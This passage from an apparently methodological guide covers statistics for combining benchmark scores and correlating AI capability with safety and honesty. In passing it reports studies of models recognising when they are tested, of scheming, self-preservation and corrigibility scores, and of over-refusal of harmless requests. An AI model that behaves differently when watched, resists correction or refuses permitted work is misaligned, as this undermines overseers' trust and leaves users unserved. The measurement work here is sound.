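The three constructions so far start from one score per benchmark. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human tests, starts from the individual questions. Its two-parameter version gives the probability that model *m* passes question *j* as

$$ P(x_{mj}=1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_m-b_j)}} $$

The model's ability is *θ*ₘ. The difficulty *b*ⱼ is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of passing, and the discrimination *a*ⱼ determines how sharply the chance rises around that point. On a question with difficulty 1 and discrimination 2, models with abilities of 0, 1 and 2 pass with probabilities of 12%, 50% and 88%. With a discrimination of 0.5, the probabilities are 38%, 50% and 62%, so the result is much weaker evidence of the model's ability.

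The weights follow from the formula. The logarithm of the probability of all of a model's answers is

$$ \theta_m \sum_j a_j x_{mj} - \sum_j a_j b_j x_{mj} - \sum_j \ln\left(1+e^{a_j(\theta_m-b_j)}\right) $$

Only the first term contains both the ability and the answers. If all models take the same questions, their estimated abilities therefore depend on their answers only through Σ*a*ⱼ*x*ₘⱼ, the sum of the discriminations of the questions each model passed. Passing a hard question adds no more to this sum than passing an easy one with the same discrimination. If three questions have discriminations of 2, 1 and 0.5, two models that each pass two of them can have totals of 3 and 1.5.

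A new benchmark adds its questions to this sum, so a long benchmark tends to count for more than a short one. The new questions can also change what *θ* measures, and therefore the discriminations of the old questions. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 192 chat models to 5,067 usable questions from eight safety benchmarks. The over-refusal benchmark OR-Bench-Hard supplies 26% of these questions, while HarmBench, which tests refusal of harmful requests, supplies only 6%. Their main analysis fitted a separate model to each benchmark, instead of one model to all the questions, and then analysed the eight abilities together. Their reasons were that an ability for a single benchmark is easy to interpret and that the estimates are more stable with so few chat models. Each benchmark also enters the later analysis as one score,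 whatever its length.

A question's discrimination is hard to estimate from a few hundred models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and picked the 25 questions with the highest estimated discrimination in the first half. In the second half, these questions kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination on AdvBench, another test of harmful requests, and 38% on HarmBench. When they added assumptions that pull extreme estimates inwards, the figures rose to 68% and 76%. An analyst who uses software defaults could get weights that mostly reflect chance.

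Item response theory changes the ranking of models very little within one benchmark. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, fitted the two-parameter model to six safety benchmarks, and the Spearman correlation between ability and the plain safety score was at least 0.97 on each. The distances between models changed far more. On Anthropic's Red Team benchmark, 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95, but their abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Replacing the plain score with ability would therefore barely change a Spearman correlation with capability, but it could change a Pearson correlation considerably, because the safest models are much further apart in ability.

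### Safetywashing's capability score

*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) standardised the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks, which range from everyday physical reasoning to medical exam questions and competition mathematics. It then used the first principal component of those scores as the capability score. This component explained 70.8% of the variance, and 78.3% in a separate analysis of 27 base models.

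Among the chat models, the capability benchmarks correlated 0.675 with one another on average. If every pair of the twelve benchmarks had that correlation, the first principal component would explain about 70% of the variance, almost exactly the reported figure. The benchmarks' weights in that component were also fairly even. Based on the published correlations between each benchmark and the capability score, a plain average of the twelve would correlate about 0.99 with the principal component.

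The choice between these two constructions therefore matters much less here than the choice of benchmarks. The capability score correlated 0.897 with the medical benchmark MedQA but only 0.615 with the mathematics benchmark MATH. In the running example, capability correlates 0.50 with honesty. If we replaced the capability score with one that correlates 0.99 with it, the correlation with honesty could be anywhere from 0.37 to 0.62, by the limits given earlier for two scoring rules. If the replacement correlated only 0.615 with the original score, the range would be −0.38 to 0.99.

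Practical constraints also affect the selection. Ren and colleagues mostly left out closed models, partly because it is hard to obtain the probabilities they assign to possible answers. To add GPT-4o in an appendix, they recomputed the capability scores without two of the twelve benchmarks, so both the set of models and the definition of capability changed.

They then computed the Spearman correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark, where higher again means safer. The results for machine ethics differed sharply:

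| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising ethical norms in everyday situations | 82.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |

More capable models knew more about ethics but behaved worse in the games and agreed with users more. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge may track capability while tests of behaviour may not, but they warn against relying on that distinction without measuring the correlation. Combining these results into a single "machine ethics" score would hide the difference. If an analyst combined models' ranks on ETHICS and sycophancy, the combined score would correlate positively with capability when ETHICS had more than about 45% of the weight and negatively when it had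 less.

Combining benchmarks that agree has the opposite effect. The five parts of ETHICS had separate correlations with capability ranging from 38.8% for deontology to 75.0% for utilitarianism, while their combined score had a correlation of 82.2%. This would be expected if each part contains some capability and some noise of its own, because averaging cancels much of the noise. A composite can therefore correlate more strongly with capability than any of its parts.

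Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 40% as low. For comparison, they note that scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American university entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%. They also describe MACHIAVELLI's −49.9% as low, so the cut-off seems to apply to the signed value. That fits their main concern, that developers could present a gain in capability as a gain in safety, because a developer can't do this with a benchmark on which more capable models score worse. But a correlation of −0.67 indicates as much overlap as +0.67, so the sign is irrelevant to whether a benchmark adds information.

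The cut-off is also more precise than the data support. With 26 models, an estimated correlation of 0.40 has a rough 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.68.

### How many dimensions safety benchmarks have

A single score suits the capability benchmarks because their results broadly agree. To see whether safety benchmark results also agree, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran a factor analysis on the eight abilities from their separate models. They included only the 134 of 192 language models that had a valid score on every question they kept.

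| Number of factors | Variance explained | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| One | 47% | RMSEA 0.32 (below 0.06 is close) |
| Two | 69% | CFI 0.88 (above 0.95 is acceptable) |
| Three | 77% | CFI 0.97 |

RMSEA measures how badly the factors reproduce the observed correlations. CFI measures how much better they fit than a model in which the benchmarks are uncorrelated. One factor clearly fails to fit, but the choice between two and three is less certain. No solution reached a close fit by RMSEA, which Fonseca Rivera and colleagues attribute to the small number of benchmarks.

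Parallel analysis is another way to choose the number of factors. The analyst generates many random datasets of the same size and keeps only the factors that are stronger than their counterparts in the random data. A version matched to the researchers' method of factor analysis retained three factors, and a version based on principal components retained two. They also fitted models directly to the individual questions. One criterion for these models favoured two dimensions, while predictions for held-out language models improved substantially up to three dimensions and only slightly beyond. The researchers use three factors throughout but consider only "at least two" a robust conclusion.

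They call the first factor refusal strictness. HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, which all test refusal of harmful requests, are at one end, and OR-Bench-Hard is at the other. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate 0.89 with each other, and their correlations with OR-Bench-Hard are between −0.67 and −0.77. The −0.7 in the invented example is therefore realistic. AdvBench also tests refusal of harmful requests, but it doesn't show this trade-off.

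The second factor, truthfulness, combines Do-Not-Answer with TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. It is nearly uncorrelated with refusal strictness (0.01). The third factor, contextual harm, combines AdvBench with the health benchmark Health-ORSC and correlates 0.65 with refusal strictness.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues advise some caution about the factor names. Do-Not-Answer makes up half of the truthfulness factor, which is odd because it is another test of refusal. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two of the eight benchmarks that score answers by string matching, a search for fixed phrases, so the third factor may partly reflect this scoring method instead of a shared trait. An analyst could check this by rescoring both with a language-model judge.

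The negative correlations matter when the benchmarks are averaged. The mean correlation between pairs is only 0.10 across all eight benchmarks and −0.18 across HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard. Reversing the sign of OR-Bench-Hard raises the second figure to 0.78. It also makes the average much easier to measure. With 25 well-chosen questions, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reproduced the ranking of models on the original average with a correlation of 0.79, and on the average with OR-Bench-Hard reversed with a correlation of 0.96.

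But the reversed average measures strictness, and it gives a model a higher score for refusing harmless requests. The original average rewards the behaviour most people want, but it combines benchmarks whose scores tend to move in opposite directions. No statistical method can settle which average to use. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues forced all the questions onto a single dimension, it again measured strictness, with loadings of 0.92 for HarmBench, 0.90 for SORRY-Bench and −0.64 for OR-Bench-Hard.

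### One name, several measures

Measures with the same name can also disagree. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports six measures related to it for 37 open models. For one, the models had to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. Another repeated the task but separated the format of a prompt from its purpose, and a third measured the distinction in the models' internal activity.

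Only one of the 15 pairwise correlations was significant. Models that were better at spotting tests changed their behaviour less when researchers reframed harmful requests, for example as hypothetical (Spearman −0.79). The correlation was −0.77 after controlling for model size and −0.74 among instruction-tuned models alone. Its p-value was below 0.001, so it would remain significant after correcting for 15 tests.

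The other 14 results are weaker evidence than they may appear, because with 32 to 36 models per pair, a correlation has to exceed about 0.34 in size to be significant, so the analysis could miss moderate links. Noise may also have hidden some links, since 13 of the 37 models were not significantly better than chance at spotting tests. Still, the ability to spot tests correlated −0.18 with the version that controlled for format and −0.11 with the internal signal, and rough 95% intervals exclude any correlation above about 0.25. Good measures of the same ability should correlate far more strongly than that. An average of the six measures would have no clear meaning, and its correlation with capability would depend heavily on which measures the analyst included.

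### Evidence for a single alignment factor

The best evidence for a single dimension comes from *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026), which tested 24 models in 904 scenarios where behaving well had some drawback, such as having to admit an error. Many scenarios had several turns of conversation. They covered 37 behaviours in six categories: honesty, safety, non-manipulation, robustness, corrigibility (accepting human correction) and scheming. A language-model judge rated each response from 1 to 5.

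Models that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on the others. About 95% of the correlations between behaviours were positive, with a mean of 0.54. The first principal component explained 60.2% of the variance and the second 7.8%, and parallel analysis retained only the first. In random data of the same size, the first component would rarely explain more than about 14%.

The results support a single alignment factor for these behaviours and models, but it is much less certain that alignment is one trait in general. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that 24 models are few for 37 behaviours, and that the pattern could arise because developers train for all of these behaviours at once. The same judge also scored a given model on every behaviour, so any general bias towards that model's style would raise all of its scores together.

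They also cite Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently a set of scores varies together, which was 0.978. For standardised scores it depends only on the mean correlation and the number of scores *k*:

$$ \alpha = \frac{k\bar{r}}{1+(k-1)\bar{r}} $$

With 37 behaviours, alpha would reach 0.80 even if the mean correlation were only 0.10. The value of 0.978 therefore adds almost no information beyond the mean correlation of 0.54, and it isn't separate evidence for one factor.

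Capability is another possible explanation. Among the 19 models with a score on Epoch AI's capability index, the alignment factor correlated 0.72 with that score. Petrova and Burden conclude that capability explains about 52% of the variance in alignment. With so few models, the confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.39 to 0.88, so the share explained could be anywhere from 16% to 78%.

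Self-preservation was the only behaviour with a negative loading, at −0.11. Petrova and Burden take this to mean that better-aligned models are less inclined to preserve themselves. But their rubric gives high scores for good behaviour, so a negative loading would mean that better-aligned models handled self-preservation slightly worse. With 24 models, a value this close to zero doesn't support either reading.

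Differences in scoring plausibly explain why Petrova and Burden's results differ from those of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues. Petrova and Burden don't include over-refusal among their six categories, and their top rating requires a response to be both appropriate and helpful. Each rating therefore already includes much of the trade-off between caution and helpfulness before behaviours are correlated. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues score caution and helpfulness on separate benchmarks, so the trade-off shows up as a negative correlation. The number of dimensions thus depends partly on how researchers write the scoring rules.

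### One index or several scores

Averaging benchmarks that agree into a single index reduces noise, which matters with a sample of 27 models. It also requires only one test instead of eight. With eight tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 34% if the tests were independent.

Combining benchmarks into an index also has a practical use. Anyone choosing a model to deploy has to weigh refusals against helpfulness anyway, and an index makes that judgement explicit. The benchmarks don't need to share a common cause. A consumer price index combines rent and bread because households pay for both, whether or not their prices rise together.

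Fonseca Rivera and colleagues argue against an unweighted average of safety benchmarks because it gives extra weight to whatever several similar benchmarks measure and hides the trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. They recommend reporting separate scores where benchmarks fall into distinct groups, and justifying the weights in any combined score. Spagliardi and colleagues likewise see safety benchmarks as testing different kinds of harm rather than one underlying competence.

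These positions conflict less than they seem to, because some indexes are meant for making decisions and others for measuring a trait. The weights in a decision index express what its users value, so they are legitimate even if the components give conflicting results, as long as the users actually hold those values. An index that measures a trait needs evidence that its components measure something in common. That evidence is fairly good for capability but poor for safety as a whole, so a claim such as "more capable models are safer" should name the kind of safety. An index of several benchmarks that all test refusal of harmful requests would be easier to defend than an index of overall safety.

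Analysts who report a combined score can make it much more useful, with little extra work, by also publishing each benchmark's correlation with capability and the correlations between the benchmarks. If these are Pearson correlations, a reader who disagrees with the weights can put different ones into the formula at the start of this section and check whether the conclusion still holds.

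## Choosing the models and estimating the uncertainty

The correlations between the dimension scores from the previous section can change depending on which models are in the panel. How far to trust the result also depends on the panel, because models from the same family provide partly redundant data.

### Chat models, base models and the frontier

Chat models are the right panel for a claim about the assistants people use, and base models are right for a claim about what a model learns before chat training. Combining the two can create a correlation that exists in neither group. Suppose half the panel is base models and half is chat models, and capability and honesty are unrelated within each half. If the chat models average two standard deviations higher on both traits, the correlation across the whole panel is 0.50, as in the running example. Such a gap is plausible because chat training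 teaches models to follow answer formats, which raises scores on most benchmarks.

The range of capability in the panel matters too. If an analyst selects models by capability, and the selected group's standard deviation is *u* times the original, a correlation of *r* becomes

$$ r' = \frac{ur}{\sqrt{1-r^2+u^2r^2}} $$

This assumes that honesty rises in a straight line with capability and scatters equally around the line everywhere. For the running example, with roughly normal capability scores, it gives:

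| Panel | Spread of capability relative to the original | Expected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The 9 most capable of the 27 models | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| All 27 models | 1 | 0.50 |
| A panel with many older and smaller models added | 2 | 0.76 |

The underlying relationship is the same in all three rows. Nine frontier models are too few to show that honesty stops improving with capability at the top, because a correlation of 0.29 from a sample that size has a 95% interval of −0.46 to 0.80. It helps to report the slope as well (for example, how many honesty points go with ten more capability points), because selecting models by capability doesn't change the expected slope.

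Epoch AI describes the same problem in its comparison of benchmarks, which have a median rank correlation of 0.73 with one another. One of them, the time-horizon measure from the research organisation METR, is based on how long tasks take people. It covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can differ more from those of other benchmarks.

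A useful check is to split the panel by release date. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 53 chat models on 56 benchmarks to see whether tests of the same concept rank models alike. Its findings held when the analysis was repeated separately on the 27 models released before October 2024 and the 26 released later.

A single unusual model can also change the correlation a lot. Suppose the analyst adds a 28th model to the running example, three standard deviations below average on capability and three above average on honesty. A tiny model that declines every question could get these scores if the scoring rule counts declining as honest. The Pearson correlation would fall from 0.50 to 0.14, while a Spearman correlation that also started at 0.50 would fall to 0.34.

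The analyst can set a rule for excluding models before seeing the result, such as requiring readable answers to at least 90% of the questions. If there is no such rule, the analyst should report the correlation with and without the excluded model.

### Missing scores

Many analysts collect scores that developers have published instead of running the benchmarks themselves. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examined the announcements of 139 model releases by 11 developers in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks highlighted in these announcements, 63.2% were each used by only one developer, and 38.5% each appeared in only one release. In 27 of the releases, the developer highlighted no benchmark.

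A table built from these announcements would be mostly empty. A few benchmarks are reported widely enough to compare developers, including GPQA Diamond, the coding test LiveCodeBench and the mathematics competition AIME 2025. But tests that include mathematics make up 41.7% of the highlights among the 15 most popular benchmarks, so a capability score based on the shared benchmarks would lean towards mathematics. The study left out model cards, the technical documents in which developers often report safety results, so an analyst could fill some of the gaps by searching them.

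The remaining scores are also a selected sample. Baack and colleagues describe the highlighted benchmarks as a curated subset that developers use to position their products. If developers publish scores mainly when the results look good, the correlation can change substantially. Suppose the true correlation between capability and honesty is 0.50, but a model enters the table only if the sum of its two standardised scores is above average. About half of the models would qualify, and the correlation among them would be only 0.04, because the selection removes the models that are weak on both traits, which contribute much of the positive correlation. If the true correlation were zero, the same selection would produce a correlation of −0.47.

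Keeping only models with every score can remove many models, even when scores are missing at random. If each of eight benchmark scores independently has a 10% chance of being missing, only 43% of models would have all eight, which would reduce 27 models to about 12.

The analyst can keep more data by computing each correlation from all the models that have both scores. The correlations then describe different sets of models, and some may be based on very few. Epoch AI requires at least five shared models for each pair of benchmarks. With only five, a correlation of 0.73 has a rough interval of −0.43 to 0.98. Filling the gaps with predictions from the other benchmarks is riskier, because the predicted scores follow the trend too closely and make it look stronger than it is. Methods that fill each gap several times with random variation can avoid this, but they still require an assumption about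 why the scores are missing.

Running every model on every benchmark is the cleanest solution. This took Desai and colleagues about 1,050 hours of computing on H200 chips, even though they used at most 1,000 questions from each benchmark. They released the scores, so someone with a new benchmark can run it on some of the same models and compare it with the existing 56 benchmarks.

### Why related models count for less

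Related models resemble one another because they share much of their training. If a developer trains one family of models heavily for honesty, every model in that family may score well on honesty, and a seventh model from it would add little evidence to the first six.

Related models resemble each other even in one-word answers. *The One-Word Census* (2026) compared 105 models on the answers that differed from the most common one. Of the 93 models with at least one relative in the study, 56 had a relative as their closest match, compared with about 43 expected if the models had picked at random among similarly common answers.

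Statisticians measure this resemblance with the intraclass correlation, the share of a score's variance that lies between families. It is 0 if models in the same family score no more alike than unrelated ones and 1 if they score identically. The design effect is the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of an estimate. For an average over clusters of *m* observations each, it is 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *ρ* is the intraclass correlation.

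Clustering can greatly reduce the effective sample size. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name particular people, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The intraclass correlation within prompts was 0.258, so the design effect was 5.90 and the 2,400 answers were equivalent to about 407 independent ones. Even a weak correlation matters when clusters are large. In *AMEL* (2026), which tested language-model judges for bias, an intraclass correlation of only 0.066 reduced the effective sample size from 8,387 to about 870 because each test item had about 133 observations.

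A correlation involves two traits, and family resemblance inflates its variance only to the extent that relatives are alike on both. With intraclass correlations *ρ*ₓ for capability and *ρ*ᵧ for honesty, the approximate design effect is

$$ 1 + (m-1)\,\rho_x\,\rho_y $$

Suppose the 27 models in the running example come from five families, an average of 5.4 each. If the intraclass correlation is 0.5 for capability and 0.8 for honesty, the design effect is 1 + (5.4 − 1) × 0.5 × 0.8 = 2.76, so the effective number of models is 27 / 2.76, or about 10. Using 10 instead of 27 widens the Fisher interval for the correlation from [0.15, 0.74] to about [−0.19, 0.86] and raises the p-value from 0.008 to about 0.15.

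| Assumption about the 27 models | Design effect | Effective number of models | 95% interval for *r* = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 1 | 27 | 0.15 to 0.74 |
| Five families of equal size | 2.76 | 10 | −0.19 to 0.86 |
| Families of 12, 6, 4, 3 and 2 models | 3.70 | 7 | −0.41 to 0.91 |
| Five equal families, models identical within each | 5.40 | 5 | −0.68 to 0.96 |

The third row is probably the most realistic, because panels often contain one or two large families. For unequal families, *m* is the sum of the squared family sizes divided by the number of models, which is 7.74 here.

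These figures indicate the rough size of the problem and are too imprecise to report as exact intervals. The formula is derived for a true correlation of zero and treats all members of a family as equally related. Five families are too few to estimate the intraclass correlations well, and Fisher's method is less accurate with so few effective observations. If models in the same family resemble one another on only one of the two traits, the formula gives no loss of effective observations.

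*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) cites advice from Perlitz and colleagues to use at least ten models when comparing benchmarks, because results from smaller panels depend heavily on which models are chosen. The 2026 study used fifteen models, which gives a standard error of about 0.27 for a rank correlation near zero. When several models in the panel are closely related, the minimum should be higher than ten and the standard error for fifteen models is larger than 0.27.

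### When families reverse the result

Families can also make a correlation misleading in direction. Here are nine invented models from three developers:

| Family | Capability of its three models | Honesty of the same models | Correlation within the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 30, 40, 50 | 46, 48, 41 | −0.69 |
| Q | 45, 55, 65 | 64, 59, 57 | −0.97 |
| R | 60, 70, 80 | 79, 72, 74 | −0.69 |
| **All nine** | | | **+0.71** |

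Within every family, the more capable models tend to be less honest, but across all nine models, capability and honesty rise together. This happens because family R is ahead of Q on both traits, and Q is ahead of P. It is an example of Simpson's paradox.

In the numerator of Pearson's formula, the products of the deviations add up to 1,180 across the nine models. Differences between family averages contribute 1,350 and differences within families contribute −170, so the total is positive even though the within-family part is negative.

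*Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) tested whether a measure of how similarly a model represents two languages predicts how well a skill carries over from one to the other. Its data points were pairs of languages tested on three models, rather than the models themselves. For the task of finding names in text, the correlation was positive within each model (+0.60, +0.37 and +0.51) but negative (−0.18) when all 396 results were pooled. The model with by far the highest average similarity was also the worst at the task.

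Pooling can also make a weak relationship look strong. Jäger (2026), in *Computational Typology*, discusses a finding that languages with more speakers have more distinct sounds. The correlation looks very strong worldwide, but within large regions it is weak and sometimes negative. Languages with few speakers and few sounds are concentrated in Oceania, Australia and the Americas, so most of the pattern comes from differences between continents.

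Both correlations in the invented table are correct. The pooled one is relevant to someone choosing among models on the market who knows only their capability. The within-family one is more relevant to a developer who wants to know how making its next model larger will affect honesty, since the training recipe stays roughly the same. An analyst who reports only the pooled correlation and concludes that scaling makes models more honest has used the wrong correlation for that claim.

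### Remedies and their costs

The easiest check is to leave out one model family at a time and recompute the correlation. *DV-Lens* (Cui, Yu and colleagues, 2026) did this for a measure computed from a model's weights without running any benchmark. Across 48 chat and other post-trained models, the measure had a Spearman correlation of 0.904 with average performance on five benchmarks. When each of 17 families was removed in turn, the correlation stayed between 0.888 and 0.909. The correlations also stayed positive every time for five versions of the measure that each used only one type of component.

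This is good evidence that no single family is responsible for the result, but the strictness of the check depends on how a family is defined. Fourteen of the 48 models belong to Alibaba's Qwen series. In a separate analysis of 21 models, Cui and colleagues counted different generations of Qwen, and a DeepSeek model distilled into Qwen, as separate families. If they did the same here, they never removed all of Qwen at once. The 48 also include three models from other developers with "Mistral" in their names, which are related to Mistral's own models regardless of the family they were assigned to.

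A narrow range of leave-one-out results also doesn't imply an equally narrow confidence interval. The jackknife, a standard method for turning such results into a standard error, multiplies the typical change by roughly the square root of one less than the number of families, which is 4 for 17 families. The largest change was 0.016, so the standard error could be as high as about 0.064, which is still small compared with 0.904.

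Leaving out one family at a time doesn't reveal a reversal either. In the invented table, the correlation is negative within every family, but the pooled correlation stays positive whichever family is left out (0.41 without P, 0.80 without Q and 0.41 without R).

Another remedy is to keep one model per family. This removes the most obvious dependence but leaves only five models in the running example, with an interval of −0.68 to 0.96. It also gives the analyst more freedom, so the rule for choosing models has to be set in advance. If the five families have 7, 6, 5, 5 and 4 models, there are 4,200 ways to choose one from each. Keeping one model per family also discards all information about relationships within families. In the invented table, keeping only the most capable model from each of P, Q and R would give a strong positive correlation.

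Analysts can instead drop models that behave too much alike, whoever made them. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) chose 114 models so that the correlation between any two models' patterns of right and wrong answers was below 0.8. This can catch related models whose connection developers haven't disclosed. It can also remove unrelated models that happen to miss the same questions, and analysts have to justify the cutoff they choose.

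The cluster bootstrap keeps all the models by resampling whole families. In the running example, the analyst draws five families at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all, and computes the correlation from all their models. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the correlations give an interval. This method needs no estimate of the intraclass correlation, but it works poorly with few families. Five families can be drawn in only 126 different combinations, and the resulting intervals tend to be too narrow.

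Desai and colleagues were in a much better position, with 31 families. They used the method to test whether accuracy on the bias benchmark BBQ correlates more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. The average difference in correlation was 0.15, with an interval of 0.07 to 0.23.

Cui and colleagues also used it to test whether their measure correlates more strongly with capability than a simpler one based on the raw weights. The simpler measure had a correlation of 0.800, which was 0.104 lower than theirs, but the interval for the difference ran from −0.023 to 0.311. Their measure's correlation with capability remained strong in their checks, but its advantage over the simpler measure is uncertain because the interval includes zero.

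A multilevel model estimates differences between model families directly. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a study of knowledge across languages, gives each family its own starting accuracy and its own rate of improvement with size. It warns that ignoring these differences would make confidence intervals too narrow. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026), which tests mathematics in several languages, includes a family term so that a family with many versions doesn't count as many independent observations.

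For the question of capability and honesty, it is worth separating the two kinds of difference:

$$ \text{honesty}_{mf} = \beta_0 + \beta_W\,(\text{capability}_{mf} - \overline{\text{capability}}_f) + \beta_B\,\overline{\text{capability}}_f + u_f + e_{mf} $$

Here *m* is a model, *f* its family, *u*ᶠ whatever else raises or lowers honesty in the whole family, and *e* the remaining error. The slope *β*_W compares models within a family, and *β*_B compares family averages. In the invented table, *β*_W is −0.28 and *β*_B is 1.00, so ten more points of capability go with 2.8 fewer points of honesty within a family but ten more points of honesty between families. A regression with a single slope for capability would blend the two slopes.

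The main drawback of a multilevel model is that it needs enough families to estimate how families vary. With five families, software will often return an estimate, but it may be little better than a guess. The model also usually assumes that family effects follow a normal distribution.

### Methods from biology and linguistics

Species and languages also share ancestors, so biologists and linguists who compare them have the same problem. Anthropologists call it Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who raised it in 1889 about comparisons between societies. *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (Macklin-Cordes and Round, 2022) describes how both fields first tried to build samples of unrelated cases, for example by taking one language per family. This discards most of the data and still doesn't guarantee independence, because families may have older connections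 that nobody has discovered.

Some researchers have instead repeated the analysis within separate groups. The linguist Matthew Dryer divided the world into five large areas and accepted a pattern as significant only if it appeared in all five. An analyst could likewise check whether the correlation is positive in each of the five model families in the running example. If each sign were decided by a coin toss, all five would be positive only 1 time in 32. This test is crude, but it would have revealed the reversal in the invented table.

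Biologists eventually changed the statistics instead of the sample. In 1985, Joseph Felsenstein showed that ordinary tests exaggerate significance when species share a family tree, and he proposed comparing differences between relatives. If two chat models come from the same base model, any difference between them arose after they split, so common inheritance can't explain it. The analyst calculates a contrast for each trait,

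$$ c = \frac{x_1 - x_2}{\sqrt{v_1 + v_2}} $$

where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the two models' scores and *v*₁ and *v*₂ the lengths of their branches since the split. Dividing by the square root allows for the fact that models have had more opportunity to diverge on longer branches. The analyst then estimates the common ancestor's score, compares it with the next branch, and works down to the root of the tree. Twenty-seven models yield 26 contrasts, which are independent if the tree is right and the traits drift at random along its branches. Correlating the capability contrasts with the honesty contrasts uses every model without counting shared ancestry twice.

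Felsenstein's method needs a tree showing how the models are related, but developers often don't disclose how they built a model. *PhyloLM* (2024) infers a tree from the models' outputs, treating the text a model produces in a given context much as geneticists treat the variant of a gene an organism carries. The trees recovered known model families and subfamilies, and Felsenstein's method could use them. *PhyloLM* also used the similarities between models to predict benchmark performance.

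It may not work as well for language models as it does for species. A model's honesty may jump in a single round of training instead of drifting along a branch. A developer can also merge two models or train one on the outputs of another, which gives a model several parents. Languages are closer to language models in this respect, because they borrow from unrelated neighbours. Dryer considered that the whole world might work as one linguistic area, in which case no sample of languages is independent. Models that learn from the same web pages might not be independent either.

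No method can extract much information from five families. If the analyst can test more models, a few from new families will usually help more than another ten from families already in the panel.

### Pearson or Spearman near a ceiling

Epoch AI uses Spearman correlations in its benchmark comparison because scores level off near the maximum, so relationships between benchmarks are unlikely to be linear. This is a reasonable default, but ranks also have a weakness near a ceiling.

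In a hypothetical example, eight models with capability scores from 1 to 8 score 20, 55, 80, 92, 97, 98.5, 99.2 and 99.6% on an honesty benchmark. The Spearman correlation is 1.00 and the Pearson correlation is 0.85. The top four models are within 2.6 points of each other. On a benchmark of 500 questions, the random error at such scores is around half a point, so some of these models could easily swap places in a second test. In the extreme case where all four came out in reverse order, the Spearman correlation would fall to 0.76, but the Pearson correlation only to 0.84.

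The bend in the curve distorts Pearson's coefficient, and noise among models that the benchmark can't separate distorts Spearman's. Removing benchmarks that are too easy may be better than choosing between the two coefficients. Desai and colleagues measured the normalised gap between the best model and the median model on each benchmark and excluded the four where it was below 0.05. An analyst who has to keep such a benchmark can convert each score *p* to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which stretches the distances between scores near the ceiling. This straightens the relationship for Pearson's coefficient but also magnifies the noise in those scores.

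Spearman's coefficient is a better fit than Pearson's for the claim that more capable models tend to rank higher on honesty, but Pearson's fits a claim about how much honesty changes with capability. When the two coefficients differ widely, a scatter plot usually shows whether a curve, a ceiling or one unusual model is responsible.

### How noise weakens a correlation

The earlier formula for ceilings covered random error in only one score. The fraction in it is the score's reliability, the share of its variance that reflects true differences between models. With unrelated errors in both scores, the formula becomes

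$$ r_{\text{observed}} \approx r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\text{reliability}_x \times \text{reliability}_y} $$

Suppose the true correlation between capability and honesty is 0.60. If the capability score has a reliability of 0.9 and the honesty score has a reliability of 0.5, the expected correlation is 0.60 × √(0.9 × 0.5), or about 0.40. Averaging many benchmarks often makes capability scores fairly reliable, while an honesty score may depend on a single short test. A correlation can therefore be weak mainly because the honesty test is unreliable.

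An analyst can estimate a benchmark's reliability by splitting its questions into two random halves and correlating the models' scores on them. If the correlation between halves is *h*, the reliability of the whole benchmark is 2*h*/(1 + *h*). A correlation of 0.33 between halves corresponds to a reliability of 0.5.

This method measures only the uncertainty from the choice of benchmark questions. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) show that the uncertainty in a ranking depends heavily on what counts as noise. They ranked 15 models on MMLU's 57 subjects, using 100 versions of the prompt. When they treated every answer as a separate observation, the order of the models was clear. When they treated the subjects as a sample from a larger set of possible subjects, the same scores gave overlapping ranges, and three models could each have been fourth.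 Variation between prompts mattered much less. An analyst who wants "capability" to cover subjects outside the benchmark should therefore split the benchmark by subject when estimating reliability.

Dividing the observed correlation by the square root in the formula corrects for noise and turns 0.40 back into 0.60. The correction also widens the uncertainty interval. With 27 independent models, the interval for an observed correlation of 0.40 is about 0.03 to 0.68 before correction and 0.04 to 1.01 after, which extends past the largest possible correlation of 1. The result is also sensitive to the estimated reliability. If the honesty score's reliability were 0.7 instead of 0.5, the corrected correlation would be 0.50. Analysts who correct for noise should report the uncorrected correlation too.

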